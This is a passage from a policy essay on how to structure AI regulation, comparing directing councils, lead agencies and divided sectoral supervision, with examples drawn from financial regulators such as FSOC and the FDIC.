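Sharing power can make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. A council that directs its members could accuse one of applying its direction badly, and the member could blame the direction. Publishing the warning and the member's answer would at least show who had refused what. It is harder to decide which regulator should act when a fault in a model and a hospital's instructions both contribute to a mistake. The law could specify who must act while the regulators argue: the agency if the same fault appears in several sectors, and otherwise the sectoral regulator. This rule would sometimes assign the wrong body, but that is better than having both wait. Under a lead agency, a fixed deadline also settles who must act, because responsibility passes from the member to the lead on a known date.

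Double regulation is a smaller problem with a directing council because it sends no inspectors of its own to firms. Its members could still turn one direction into several incompatible rules, so the council should be able to require a joint rule. Under divided supervision, a bank that adapts a model for its own agents might answer to both the AI agency and its bank supervisor. The best solution is a single set of model tests that both accept, since Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova found that inconsistent requirements cost companies more than repeated ones.

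A lead agency has more reason to repeat a member's inspections, because it needs evidence to tell whether the member is failing. The experience at Washington Mutual is a reason not to make the agency prove danger before it can inspect. Automatic access to members' records would keep the agency informed with few extra inspections.

The council may also never use its power of direction, because members may not want to impose a direction on a colleague when they could receive one later. The threat of a direction may be enough, as it may be for the Bank of England's committee, but only if the recipient believes it, and the FDIC's threat was slow and awkward to carry out. A directing council could be required to hold a recorded vote whenever its staff judged a member's answer inadequate, so that a choice not to act would also be on record. For a lead agency, excluding the member concerned from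 the vote would remove one obstacle that the FDIC faced. The deadline for fast-moving agents should probably also be a few days instead of 60.

Divided supervision depends least on directions, because the agency can give orders to providers itself. The agency could still neglect a fault that worried only one sector. Requiring it to answer that sector's regulator publicly and by a deadline would help, though it could refuse to act on the fault.

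### Which body should come first?

Most governments start with the institutions they have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, only nine of which were dedicated AI regulators. Four in five of the bodies existed before they were given AI duties.

A council can also begin without new legislation. Regulators can usually compare which models their sectors use, agree on a common form for incident reports and rehearse a failure such as the faulty model update. But without legislation, they generally cannot make a provider hand over its customer records, bind one another by vote or use one another's powers. Each mixed design therefore needs legislation for any powers beyond voluntary cooperation.

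Starting with a council would show legislators which powers are missing. It would also give existing regulators time, which they might use to press for an agency with as little say over their sectors as possible. Waiting for an agency avoids that problem but leaves nobody looking across sectors until the agency exists, possibly for years.

A more serious worry is that a government will use a weak council as a reason not to legislate, pointing to its meetings as proof that someone is in charge. American finance gives this worry some support. Saguato notes that an informal group of regulators, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, came before FSOC. That group dated from 1988, and Congress created a council with legal powers only after the 2008 crisis. In Britain, the government decided in 2023 to rely on existing regulators, and no bill on the most powerful models had followed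 by the end of 2025.

Neither example shows that legislators would have acted sooner without the weaker arrangement. Britain's Digital Markets Unit opened without powers in 2021 and got them three years later, so an interim body does not always prevent a law. The United States has no council for AI agents, and Congress still has not created a dedicated AI regulator.

The worry is therefore a better argument for designing the council carefully than for going without one. Lawmakers could require the council to publish every request that a provider or member refuses, and to report within a year on the powers it lacks. They could also give it an end date. Mehta wants lawmakers to renew his reporting system periodically, so that a hostile government cannot simply inherit it. For the council, an end date would force lawmakers to decide whether to replace a weak body with something stronger. They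 might also let it lapse with nothing in its place, so the date should leave enough time to pass a law.
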